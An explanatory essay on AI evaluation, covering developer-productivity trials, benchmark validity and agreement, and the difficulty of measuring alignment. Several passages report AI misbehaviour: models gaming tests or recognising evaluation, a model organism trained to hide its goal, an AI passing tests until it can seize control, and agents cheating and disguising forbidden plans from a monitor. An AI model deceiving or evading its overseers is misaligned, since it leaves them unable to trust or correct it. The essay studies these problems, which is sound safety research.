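Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models the developers used, had a horizon of about an hour on METR's chart at the time. The developers' familiarity with their projects helps reconcile the two results. If outside contractors would have needed 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's own code, these two-hour tasks would count as 10 to 36 hours on the chart, well beyond the model's horizon. That would explain why AI didn't help much. The developers were also free not to use AI, so the slowdown suggests that they often misjudged when it was worth using.

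METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer AI tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI would have saved the most time, so METR thinks the real speedup was larger.

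Asking people directly avoids that problem but brings back the misjudgment. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gains in speed and value can differ because people take on tasks that AI has made easier. A researcher may spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken weeks, even though the project hardly needs one. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

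### From more code to more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, to agents that carry out a whole assignment alone. For developers who had adopted every type, output was higher by these factors:

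| What one counts | Output with AI, relative to output without it |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge finished changes) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions) | 1.3 |

So commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks: someone still has to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. They model each stage of production as a combination of the output X of the stage before it and human effort H. Their estimates imply that X is a poor substitute for H. If both have equal weight (a simplification), the output of a stage is

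Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When X and H both equal 1, Y is also 1. If AI multiplies X by 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited X, it would rise to only 1.26. Further progress in writing code would then add almost nothing to Y until people review faster or AI takes over part of the reviewing.

The same study also covered four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them; the data don't show which.

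This count of releases didn't come from a randomised trial. It leaves out software that companies build for their own use, and any improvement in what each release contains. But *Who is using AI to code (2026)*, a study in *Science* of more than 30 million commits, shows a similar contrast. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, while the estimated gain in developers' quarterly output was 3.6%.

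### The choices a measure of work requires

A software company could use any row of the table above to report how much AI has increased its output, and the reported increase would be anywhere from 30% to more than 1,600%, depending on the row. Measuring work avoids having to define reasoning, but someone still has to define the work, which is usually easier because the company can ask what its customers pay for.

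Measuring finished work also requires deciding whose work the model would replace and what standard the result must meet. The standard can change the score a great deal. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents succeed much less often when scoring considers the overall quality of the work instead of relying on automatic tests. A maintainer could still reject code that passes every test.

The cost of failure matters just as much, and it is part of what Freiesleben and Zezulka call consequential validity. Suppose a finished task is worth V and a failed attempt costs C. Using the model pays off on average if

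p × V > (1 − p) × C

where p is the success rate. If a failure costs as much as a success is worth, the model needs to succeed more than half the time. If a failure costs four times as much, the model needs more than 80%, and if it costs 49 times as much, more than 98%. For the invented model with a 60-minute horizon, the longest tasks worth delegating would then last 60 minutes, 12 minutes and about 40 seconds.

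The 40-second figure comes from the far end of a curve, which METR doesn't have the data to check. The METR author thinks some jobs do require success rates of 98% or more, but estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. The original suite had 170 tasks in total.

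## The view that some goals, such as AI alignment, cannot yet be benchmarked

Nobody can yet tell whether an AI system is aligned, because the hardest part of alignment is how a system behaves when nobody can check, and researchers disagree about what success would be. Some conclude that the field isn't ready for a benchmark, and that a premature one would draw researchers towards whatever they can measure. Others think researchers can already measure parts of the problem, and that the field suffers because they don't.

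### What it would mean to solve alignment

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, starts from two goals. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power in ways their designers and users didn't intend, until the systems dominate and people are sidelined or dead. Benefits means having access to the main things a superintelligent AI could do for people, such as curing diseases. He calls an AI superintelligent if it is far better than any human expert at almost every mental task. On his definition, people solve the alignment problem if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents, and become able to get the main useful work out of them safely.

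People can also avoid disaster without solving alignment in Carlsmith's sense. They might never build such agents, or might build them and use them only for mathematics in a sealed environment. The safety record would be perfect in either case, so a perfect record can't show that anyone has solved alignment.

He also lists stricter standards that other people seem to have in mind:

| Standard | What it would require |
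| --- | --- |
| Safety at all scales | People could safely go on to build the most powerful AI agents possible |
| Fully competitive safety | They could do so while keeping up with extremely reckless rivals |
| Permanent safety | Loss of control never happens |
| Near-term safety | Loss of control doesn't happen in, say, the first few decades after superintelligence |
| Complete alignment | The AI fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection |

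Carlsmith's definition requires none of these. One company could solve the problem in his sense while a rival's AI was already out of control. He accepts this because he mainly wants people to have safe, superintelligent help with whatever comes next. So two researchers who say they work on "solving alignment" may have very different goals.

Even with a definition this careful, it is hard to see what the test items would be. The agents it describes don't exist yet. Whether an AI seeks power depends on its goals and on what it could get away with, so the same model might be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. The word "intended" is also unclear in some cases. Suppose a company's written rules imply that its AI should lie about its own safety features when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it, and the company never considered that case. Carlsmith finds it hard to say what the company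 intended. He thinks the flagrant cases are clear and that preventing them would help a great deal. That seems right, but nobody can stage the most flagrant case, a real loss of control, as a test.

### Who decides what counts as harm

An AI that does what its developers intend may still do terrible things. If a dictator puts an AI in command of an army and the AI invades a neighbour as he wished, Carlsmith doesn't count it as having gone rogue. He also worries that human control of AI could itself be unjust if AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally. His definition deliberately leaves both issues open. Most safety benchmarks test for harmful behaviour rather than rogue behaviour, so someone has to decide what is harmful.

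*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that a few powerful institutions make most of these decisions and that people then treat the results as neutral facts. One of its examples is Perspective API, a program that rates how toxic a text is. A widely used toxicity benchmark relies on it, and larger collections of tests include that benchmark, so many researchers have adopted one program's definition of toxicity despite its known biases. Paid annotators work under strict instructions, and their labels tend to reflect what the client wants rather than their own views. Branford and Kraft want evaluation to be local and recurring, with public venues where the people affected can contest it.

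A single safety score can hide a lot of judgment. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Applied to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, the formula gives:

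| Type of request | Refused in the test | Requests per million conversations' queries | Not refused, per million queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,000 |

(The paper prints different results for the last two rows, but they don't follow from its formula.) The refusal rates look fairly similar, but the model would let through about 800 times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests. Whether sexual content is the bigger problem depends on how bad one response of each kind is, which we can't determine by counting responses.

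The same team tried weighting failures by severity in a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the team's estimate of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These estimates depend on rough assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such help, but they still show that two models can be equally safe by one reasonable measure and very unequal by another.

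Harm can still be measured. Nearly everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help someone make a nerve agent, and a benchmark can test for that. When people disagree, a benchmark's builders can state whose judgment the labels reflect, as Yu and colleagues recommend, and treat disagreement between groups as information instead of averaging it away. It is much harder to defend a single score for how "safe" or "aligned" a model is, because the builders must decide how to weigh one person's idea of harm against another's to produce it.

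### Safety scores that follow general ability

A rising safety score may also just mean that a model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated this in *Safetywashing* (2024), named for the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety. They collected dozens of models' scores on standard tests of abilities such as knowledge and reasoning, then combined them into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture the most variation between models. Finally, they calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their capability ranking.

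Scores on many safety tests, including well-known tests of moral judgment and truthfulness, correlated closely with models' general capability. Those scores would probably have risen as companies built larger models, whether or not anyone worked on safety. Scores on other tests, including some for bias, were much less tied to capability.

The choice of metric can make the difference. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a common way to grade stated confidence, followed capability closely, while a direct measure of calibration error did not. The Brier score is the average of

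(stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model B is right 95% of the time and always claims to be certain, so its score is 0.05 × 1² = 0.05. Model B gets much the better score although it is overconfident and A is perfectly calibrated, because the Brier score also rewards being right.

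Desai and colleagues later found that accuracy on BBQ behaved more like a reasoning score than a bias score, which fits this pattern. But a low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety test good, since a test that scored models at random would also be uncorrelated with capability.

### Tests that a system could see through

Benchmarking assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) gives four reasons why AI safety may not be like car safety, where engineers can crash a car and learn roughly what would happen in a real accident.

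He names the first after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won seven Tours de France while hiding his use of banned drugs. Suppose researchers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving people less often. It may have become more honest, or better at hiding. If the model deceives people in a share d of cases, and the test catches a share c of those, then

observed rate of deception = d × c

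A deception benchmark can show the same improvement whether real deception falls or rises. Suppose the observed rate of deception falls from 8% to 4%. If the test caught 80% of deception both times, real deception fell from 10% to 5%. But if the model learned to hide deception better and the test caught only 20% the second time, real deception rose from 10% to 20%.

His second reason is that a system may behave well only while people are in charge, like King Lear's daughters, who flattered him until he had given them his kingdom. An AI that wanted to avoid modification would have a reason to pass every test until it had a real chance to take control. Nobody can test cleanly for this, because the test would have to give the AI that chance, with real consequences if it took over.

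For his third reason, Karnofsky compared AI safety research to studying human medicine using only mice. He thought AI systems weren't yet capable enough to show the behaviour that worried him, such as deceiving their supervisors. That part is out of date, because METR found frequent cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and AI agents in a 2026 study planned ways to mislead the program that reviewed their work. Researchers now have real examples to study, although only the ones they caught.

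Finally, he compares superintelligent AI to first contact with extraterrestrials. Methods that work on AI of roughly human ability might fail on something far more capable, possibly without anyone noticing.

Even without deception, passing ordinary tests is weak evidence that a model almost never fails. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/n. A model that passes ten thousand tests could therefore still have a failure rate of 0.03%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for a system that handles ten million requests a day. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which Karnofsky doubts.

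### Marks's proposal

Interpreting an observed rate of deception requires knowing c, the share of deception that the test catches. Researchers can estimate something like c by deliberately building a model with a hidden flaw and seeing whether an investigator finds it. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks (2025) wants to make this a standard measure of progress for one part of the field.

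Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, envies researchers who know exactly what they are trying to improve. People who design neural networks try to lower perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They agree that lowering it is usually progress, even though the measure isn't perfect. An alignment researcher has a harder time explaining the job. Marks imagines one who says that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) are only "test cases" for a general solution. This researcher wouldn't be sure that fixing one without affecting the other was real progress on alignment.

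He thinks this vagueness is harmful. Newcomers don't know what to work on. Researchers argue about which approaches are working because they can't measure progress, so they defer to a few prominent people who disagree with one another and may be wrong. Researchers also can't easily tell partway through a project whether it is going well.

His proposal covers only alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for worrying behaviour or goals. Researchers first train a test model with a known flaw, often called a model organism. An AI agent investigates the model without knowing the flaw, and the researchers record how often it succeeds over many runs. They then give the agent a new tool and repeat the investigation, and the tool is useful if the agent succeeds more often.

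For example, several groups have built tools that describe how two versions of a model differ, and it is hard to tell which is best. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Marks suggests giving each tool to the same auditing agent and counting how often the agent discovers that a model has developed this broader misbehavior. Because the auditor is an AI agent, anyone can easily repeat the test, whereas a human auditor who has learned the answer can't take part again.

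### What Ngo and Marks still disagree about

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms. In his view, great science introduces new concepts, and nobody can compare these with the old ones on a scale chosen beforehand. Before Darwin, nobody could have listed the biological problems that evolution would solve, because writing the list would have been about as hard as finding the theory. Ngo thinks that if physicists after Galileo had picked some numbers to improve, they would have missed most of what came later.

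He also defends much of what Marks complains about. He thinks newcomers should be unsure what to work on, because the subject is confusing, and that researchers should disagree about which approaches are promising and learn to judge for themselves. He wants them to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and fears that a shared score would lead them to optimise a proxy that someone else designed.

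Marks answered that a good way to prove an insight is to solve a problem nobody else can solve, as atomic physicists did in 1945 when they produced a far larger explosion per gram than earlier physicists had thought possible. He pointed out that Ngo's argument would count against setting any concrete problem in advance, whether or not it came with a number. He also agreed with Ngo that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", and said he was proposing one measure after working on auditing for some time, not asking people to invent measures for alignment in general.

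Ngo expects any measure of alignment designed today to be bad, because people don't understand the problem well enough to choose a good one. Marks thinks people should judge the auditing measure on its details, and he complains that Ngo never explains what is wrong with it. Marks has the stronger argument, because people can understand auditing well enough to measure it without understanding alignment as a whole. But Ngo's doubt still applies when someone treats a better auditing score as progress on alignment.

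Another commenter sided with Marks, arguing that alignment is mainly engineering. The aim is to build AI with certain properties, and engineers often succeed before scientists can explain why, as they did with speech recognition. But speech engineers could check their results against correct transcripts, while researchers have no comparable reference for a model's hidden goals unless they planted those goals themselves.

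### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planting flaws in a model lets researchers measure an auditor's recall, the share of the flaws present that it finds. With an ordinary model, they can check whether the problems an auditor reports are real, but not how many it missed. But an auditor may be good at finding planted flaws and bad at finding others. Suppose it finds 80% of planted flaws but only 20% of natural ones. A developer who fixes everything it reports might think that only 20% of the natural flaws remain, when the actual figure is 80%.

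Marks raises this danger himself. When he wrote, the field had only one good test model for open-ended audits. Its developers had trained it to do whatever it believed the systems that score AI answers would rate highly, and not to reveal this goal. Much of its misbehaviour was never directly trained, which makes the model fairly realistic. But the training also made it odd in ways unrelated to its flaw. The training even included documents that more or less stated the hidden goal, so an auditor who got the model to repeat one would immediately learn most of what the audit was meant to uncover.

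Because the researchers had only one test model, they also had to use it both to improve the auditing agent and to measure the agent's performance, so the test was not held out. This is a bigger problem in auditing than usual, because most of the work is thinking of the right hypothesis, and checking it is comparatively easy. A researcher who knows that a test model sabotages the training of its successor might unintentionally write instructions that steer the agent towards that hypothesis.

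More test models would help, but they take a long time to build. Marks estimates that this one took one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work, and that he could now make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months. At that rate, one person would need two and a half to five years to build 20. Building more also wouldn't settle what to plant in them. Marks wants test models that represent the misaligned models people might really encounter, but as with tests of general ability, there is no list to sample from.

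To get closer to natural flaws, he suggests using older commercial models whose problems came to light after release. An auditor could try to find reward hacking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or sycophancy in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. These flaws are natural, but ordinary users noticed them, and a recent auditing agent's training data may describe them.

Some comments on the post go further. One commenter points out that current models are bad at concealing information, so provoking them in conversation works very well. That probably wouldn't work on the models he worries about most, and a tool that scores well today might be useless on them. Another says that even an auditor that found every planted flaw wouldn't convince them that a new model was aligned, because a capable system could exploit any remaining blind spots. Marks's measure still helps people choose between tools,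 as rankings help engineers, because a tool that misses flaws its testers know about is unlikely to find subtler ones.

### Ten failures with names

By August 2026, researchers had reported a large success with benchmarks for particular alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten such failures in other models. The failures included sycophancy, deception under pressure, obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document, and sounding confident about things the model doesn't know.

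For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and apply it to a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the questions. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

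share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve any one of them. They also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Because they compared each model with itself before and after brief training, a general rise in ability is unlikely to explain the gains.

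The agents made progress on all ten failures, and for each, the leading method also improved the model's score on a further benchmark the agents didn't know about. The methods mostly worked in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over, so it mattered that several tests measured the same failure in different ways.

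Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers spent at most eight hours on an idea and couldn't revise it after submitting it, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, which partly reflects luck.

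In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A strong model might pass such an audit by recognising that it is being tested, so the team rejected any method that increased this awareness. This guards against one form of the Lance Armstrong problem, but only if the awareness can be detected.

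A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of the detected cheating affected the methods the team reported.

This is good evidence that researchers can reduce an alignment failure once they can describe it and test for it in several ways. It also weakens the claim that alignment research can't consist of raising scores, since for these ten failures it evidently can. But the hidden benchmark tested the same failure with different material. To learn about alignment more generally, researchers would have to hide a whole failure, for example by training a model against nine of them and checking whether the tenth also improved. There is reason to doubt that it always would, since Chen and colleagues note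 that reducing one failure can make another worse, which is why Sonnet 5 had to work on all ten together.

They also say that their agents can do nothing about a failure for which no benchmark exists. Most existing benchmarks wouldn't reveal a new kind of failure. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 tested for familiar risks in predetermined ways, and only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. Other failures might appear only when a model works alone for days, which would make every attempt to fix them slow and expensive compared with half an hour of training.

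Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the records of earlier generations of AI to predict which failures the next generation will have. They would also like a system that could quickly turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. This could greatly shorten the delay between noticing a problem and being able to work on it, but somebody would still have to notice the problem first.

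## Do benchmarks agree when nobody has defined what they measure?

If several independent tests rank AI systems in the same order, it matters less which test people use or how carefully its builders defined the target. That would strongly support the view that a shared task and a hidden test are enough to measure progress. Image classifiers mostly kept their order when researchers changed the pictures, but language models are a harder case because they do many jobs and learn from different data. People who want an argument for every claim also worry that tests which all agree may not be measuring separate things.

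### Counting pairs

A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau, which compares them one pair of systems at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Suppose one test ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D. Four models make six pairs. The tests agree on the order of five pairs and disagree only about B and C, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Without ties, the share of pairs that both tests put in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.67 means 83% of pairs and a tau of 0 means 50%.

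*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 language models on each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings for every pair of benchmarks. The average Kendall's tau was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks ordered 76% of model pairs the same way, on average, and disagreed on about a quarter.

Benchmarks on the same subject can also rank models differently. The tau between the study's two mathematics benchmarks was only 0.55, so a buyer who wants a model for mathematics could compare mathematics scores and still not know which model to choose.

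### Models that have practised the test

Hardt's explanation is that some models, like the student who crammed for the exam, have had more practice at the kind of question a benchmark asks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Unlike contamination, it doesn't involve the test items themselves. A company might, for example, add thousands of multiple-choice science questions to its training data because it knows people will test the model on them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this cheating, but it distorts comparisons between models. Hiding the test items doesn't prevent the distortion, since the model has practised on similar ones.

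Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested whether benchmarks would agree more if every model had the same preparation. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they trained it on that benchmark's own training examples and used separate examples to choose the best version. With 61 models and 24 benchmarks, this produced 1,464 trained models. The average tau rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked 88% of model pairs in the same order on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Natural Questions Open, a test of factual questions, had been the worst outlier, and its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

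The results by subject are more mixed:

| Benchmarks compared | Average tau, models as released | Average tau after the same training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics with mathematics | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics with commonsense reasoning | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Language understanding with language understanding | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Language understanding with question answering | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Medicine with medicine | 0.62 | 0.80 |
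| Medicine with question answering | 0.64 | 0.81 |

Before the extra training, the two mathematics benchmarks agreed better with commonsense reasoning than with each other, but afterwards they agreed best with each other. We would expect this if models differ in something like mathematical ability and unequal practice had hidden the difference, though the evidence comes from only one pair of benchmarks. The same did not happen for language understanding or medicine, where the benchmarks agreed about as well with question-answering benchmarks as with one another.

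The extra training might have created the agreement instead of revealing it. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) on articles, forum posts and scientific papers from 2025. All the models were older than that, so they couldn't have seen these texts. For base models, which haven't yet learned to follow instructions, the perplexity ranking before any extra training matched the benchmark rankings after it with an average tau of 0.78. Since the order was already there, the extra training can't have produced it. The match was weaker for models that had learned to follow instructions (0.51), probably because learning to do so makes them worse at predicting ordinary text.

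This is fairly strong evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement. It doesn't show whether that preparation taught the models the subject, the expected form of an answer, or both.

The models in the study were also far behind the best current ones. None had more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Most of the benchmarks were multiple choice, and the team dropped six because of anomalies during training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, which may have removed some of the cases where the remedy works worst. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, and almost any test can distinguish it from one 200 times its size. The size range can't explain why agreement rose, because the same models were used before and after, but it makes 0.76 a poor guide to how well tests would agree about five rival flagship models.

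Many newer benchmarks have no training examples. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need any. This method made the rankings on the same two mathematics benchmarks agree much more closely.

Equal training also changes what the test measures. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (Zhang, 2026) explains that an ordinary leaderboard shows which model works best immediately, while the new ranking shows which tends to adapt best. An engineer who plans to train the model further wants the new ranking.

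For safety, how a model behaves when released usually matters more than how it would behave after further training. People use the version the company released, which may not be honest even if training could make it so. None of the 24 benchmarks tested safety. Giving models equal training might show whether unequal practice explains the disagreement Desai and colleagues found among safety tests, but it wouldn't show which released model is safest.

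### General ability or size

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt also measured how much of the variation in all the scores a single number per model could capture. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most between models. This combination, the first principal component, accounted for 70% of the variation when the models were tested as released and 86% after equal training.

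This number rises with the amount of computing used to train a model, so it may not measure a general ability analogous to the general intelligence that psychologists infer from people's test results.

If pupils aged six to sixteen took tests in reading, arithmetic and geography, their scores would correlate strongly because older pupils do better at everything. This wouldn't show that reading and arithmetic are the same ability. One would have to compare pupils of the same age to find that out. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues looked only at the Qwen models, which all come from one company, a single component accounted for 93% of the variation after equal training. Those models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so the component may partly reflect differences in size.

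In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate model size from ability. Kearns used scores for 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, on 19 multiple-choice tasks such as detecting sarcasm or tracking shuffled objects. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve predicting a model's score from its number of parameters, subtracted the prediction from the actual score, and checked whether the remainders were still correlated across tasks. Accounting for size reduced the average Spearman correlation between tasks by about a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.48. Spearman correlation also measures agreement between rankings, but its values aren't comparable with tau.

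Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor other researchers had reported is best explained as a proxy for size. Kearns used factor models, which treat each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus an error specific to the task. In a standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. When Kearns let size influence the factors and used an S-shaped relation between ability and score, three smaller factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%.

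However, Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped relation but without size, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the S-shaped relation broke up the dominant factor, and adding size barely changed the split. Size also predicted only 47% of the variation in the original dominant factor. Kearns's full model predicted scores on unseen tasks with a smaller average error than a model based on principal components, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

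Model size explains part of what these tests have in common, but probably not most of it. The rest may reflect something other than general ability. Parameter counts don't capture how much text a model was trained on, which can vary widely between models of the same size. The thousands of models on the leaderboard share only 64 architectures, so many are probably closely related and have similar strengths. All 19 tasks were also multiple choice, and Desai and colleagues found that a shared format can make benchmarks agree even when their subjects differ. Zhang lists data quality and model design among the possible components of the common factor, but considers its nature an open question.

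Size and general ability can both explain why a larger model does better at everything, because its size may give it a general ability, just as growing older makes pupils better at arithmetic. Separating the two matters when a company claims that its model is good at reasoning in particular. That claim would require reasoning tests to agree with one another more than with other tests, among models of similar size and training.

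### Tests as voters

When tests disagree, people often combine the results into one ranking. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare this to an election in which the models are candidates and the tests are voters who rank them.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every method of combining such rankings has a flaw. With three or more candidates and voters who may rank them in any order, no method can meet all of these conditions:

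- No single voter always decides the result.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how the voters rank those two.

HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, ranks models by how often they beat other models, which breaks the last condition. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tests, so A leads. Then someone adds model C, which is worse than B on every test but beats A on the two tests that A lost to B. A now wins six of its ten comparisons and B wins seven, so B takes the lead even though neither A nor B has changed.

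Averaging the scores avoids this problem but creates another, because a test on which scores vary widely counts for more. Suppose model A scores 80% and 60% on two tests, and model B scores 70% and 68%, so A's average is one point higher. If half the labels on the first test are replaced with random ones, and each model is right half the time on those items, the first-test scores become 65% and 60%. A is still better on the first test and B on the second, but B now has the higher average, 64% to A's 62.5%.

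Zhang and Hardt measured how much such changes could alter real rankings. For seven benchmarks that average their scores, they searched for the pattern of random labels that would change the ranking most. The more a benchmark's tests disagreed, the more its ranking could change (a correlation of 0.96). SuperGLUE, whose tests are fairly similar, was among the more stable benchmarks. The tests in the OpenLLM Leaderboard disagreed much more, and the worst pattern reversed the order of 54% of all pairs of models.

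This is a worst case, because the search could randomise almost every label in some tests. But even when it had to keep at least half the labels in each test unchanged, it could reverse 13% of the pairs and move one model by 45% of the length of the leaderboard.

They also studied eleven benchmarks that combine rankings, adding weaker models to see whether the order of the top fifth changed. In more than half of the benchmarks, some top model could move by at least half the length of that top group. This could mean as few as two places in seven of the eleven, which had only 26 models each and so a top fifth of about five. The link with disagreement was also weaker here, at 0.61.

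A developer can exploit the same weakness deliberately. *How Hard is it to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on selected benchmark data as a kind of bribery, in which someone pays voters to rank a candidate higher. The developer has to choose which tests to train on so that its model comes first overall.

Builders of broad benchmarks include varied tests because they can't say exactly what general ability is, but the variety makes the overall ranking depend on details that have nothing to do with the models. If all the tests agree, the ranking is stable, but most of the tests add little. Equal training eases the problem by making the tests agree more, and Zhang and colleagues accept that fewer benchmarks would then be enough.

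### Epoch's single scale

The research institute Epoch AI combines benchmarks in another way in its Capabilities Index. It borrows from item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. Each model gets one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability grows. The expected score is

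score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model should score 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. Kearns uses a similar curve with an extra term for lucky guesses. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the curves match the known scores as closely as possible.

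An old model may have been tested only on easy benchmarks and a new one only on hard benchmarks, but the fit can place both on the same scale if enough other models have been tested on both kinds. This helps track progress over many years, because researchers stop using benchmarks once they become saturated. Giving each benchmark its own slope also keeps a benchmark from dominating the index just because its scores vary widely.

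This approach assumes that one number, C, is enough to describe each model. Suppose a mathematics benchmark and a language benchmark happen to have identical curves, and a model scores 88% on the first and 50% on the second. No value of C fits both scores. The least-squares fit predicts 69% on each, so the model's real strength in mathematics counts as error in the fit. Adding five more mathematics benchmarks to the collection would raise the model's C even though the model hasn't changed.

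For the small models that Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt studied, a single number captured 86% of the variation in benchmark scores when the models had equal training, but only 70% when they didn't. The index uses scores of models as released, so it can't separate a model's ability from its preparation for the tests. A developer that trains on the kinds of task in the index could raise its model's C without making the model better at anything else.

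### Whether the tests miss the same thing

Benchmarks can agree with one another and still all omit the same qualities. All 24 benchmarks in the equal-training study pose short questions with known answers. None tests how well a model works for a day, corrects its own mistakes or behaves when nobody is checking. Even if all 24 ranked the models identically, the models could fall in any order on those qualities.

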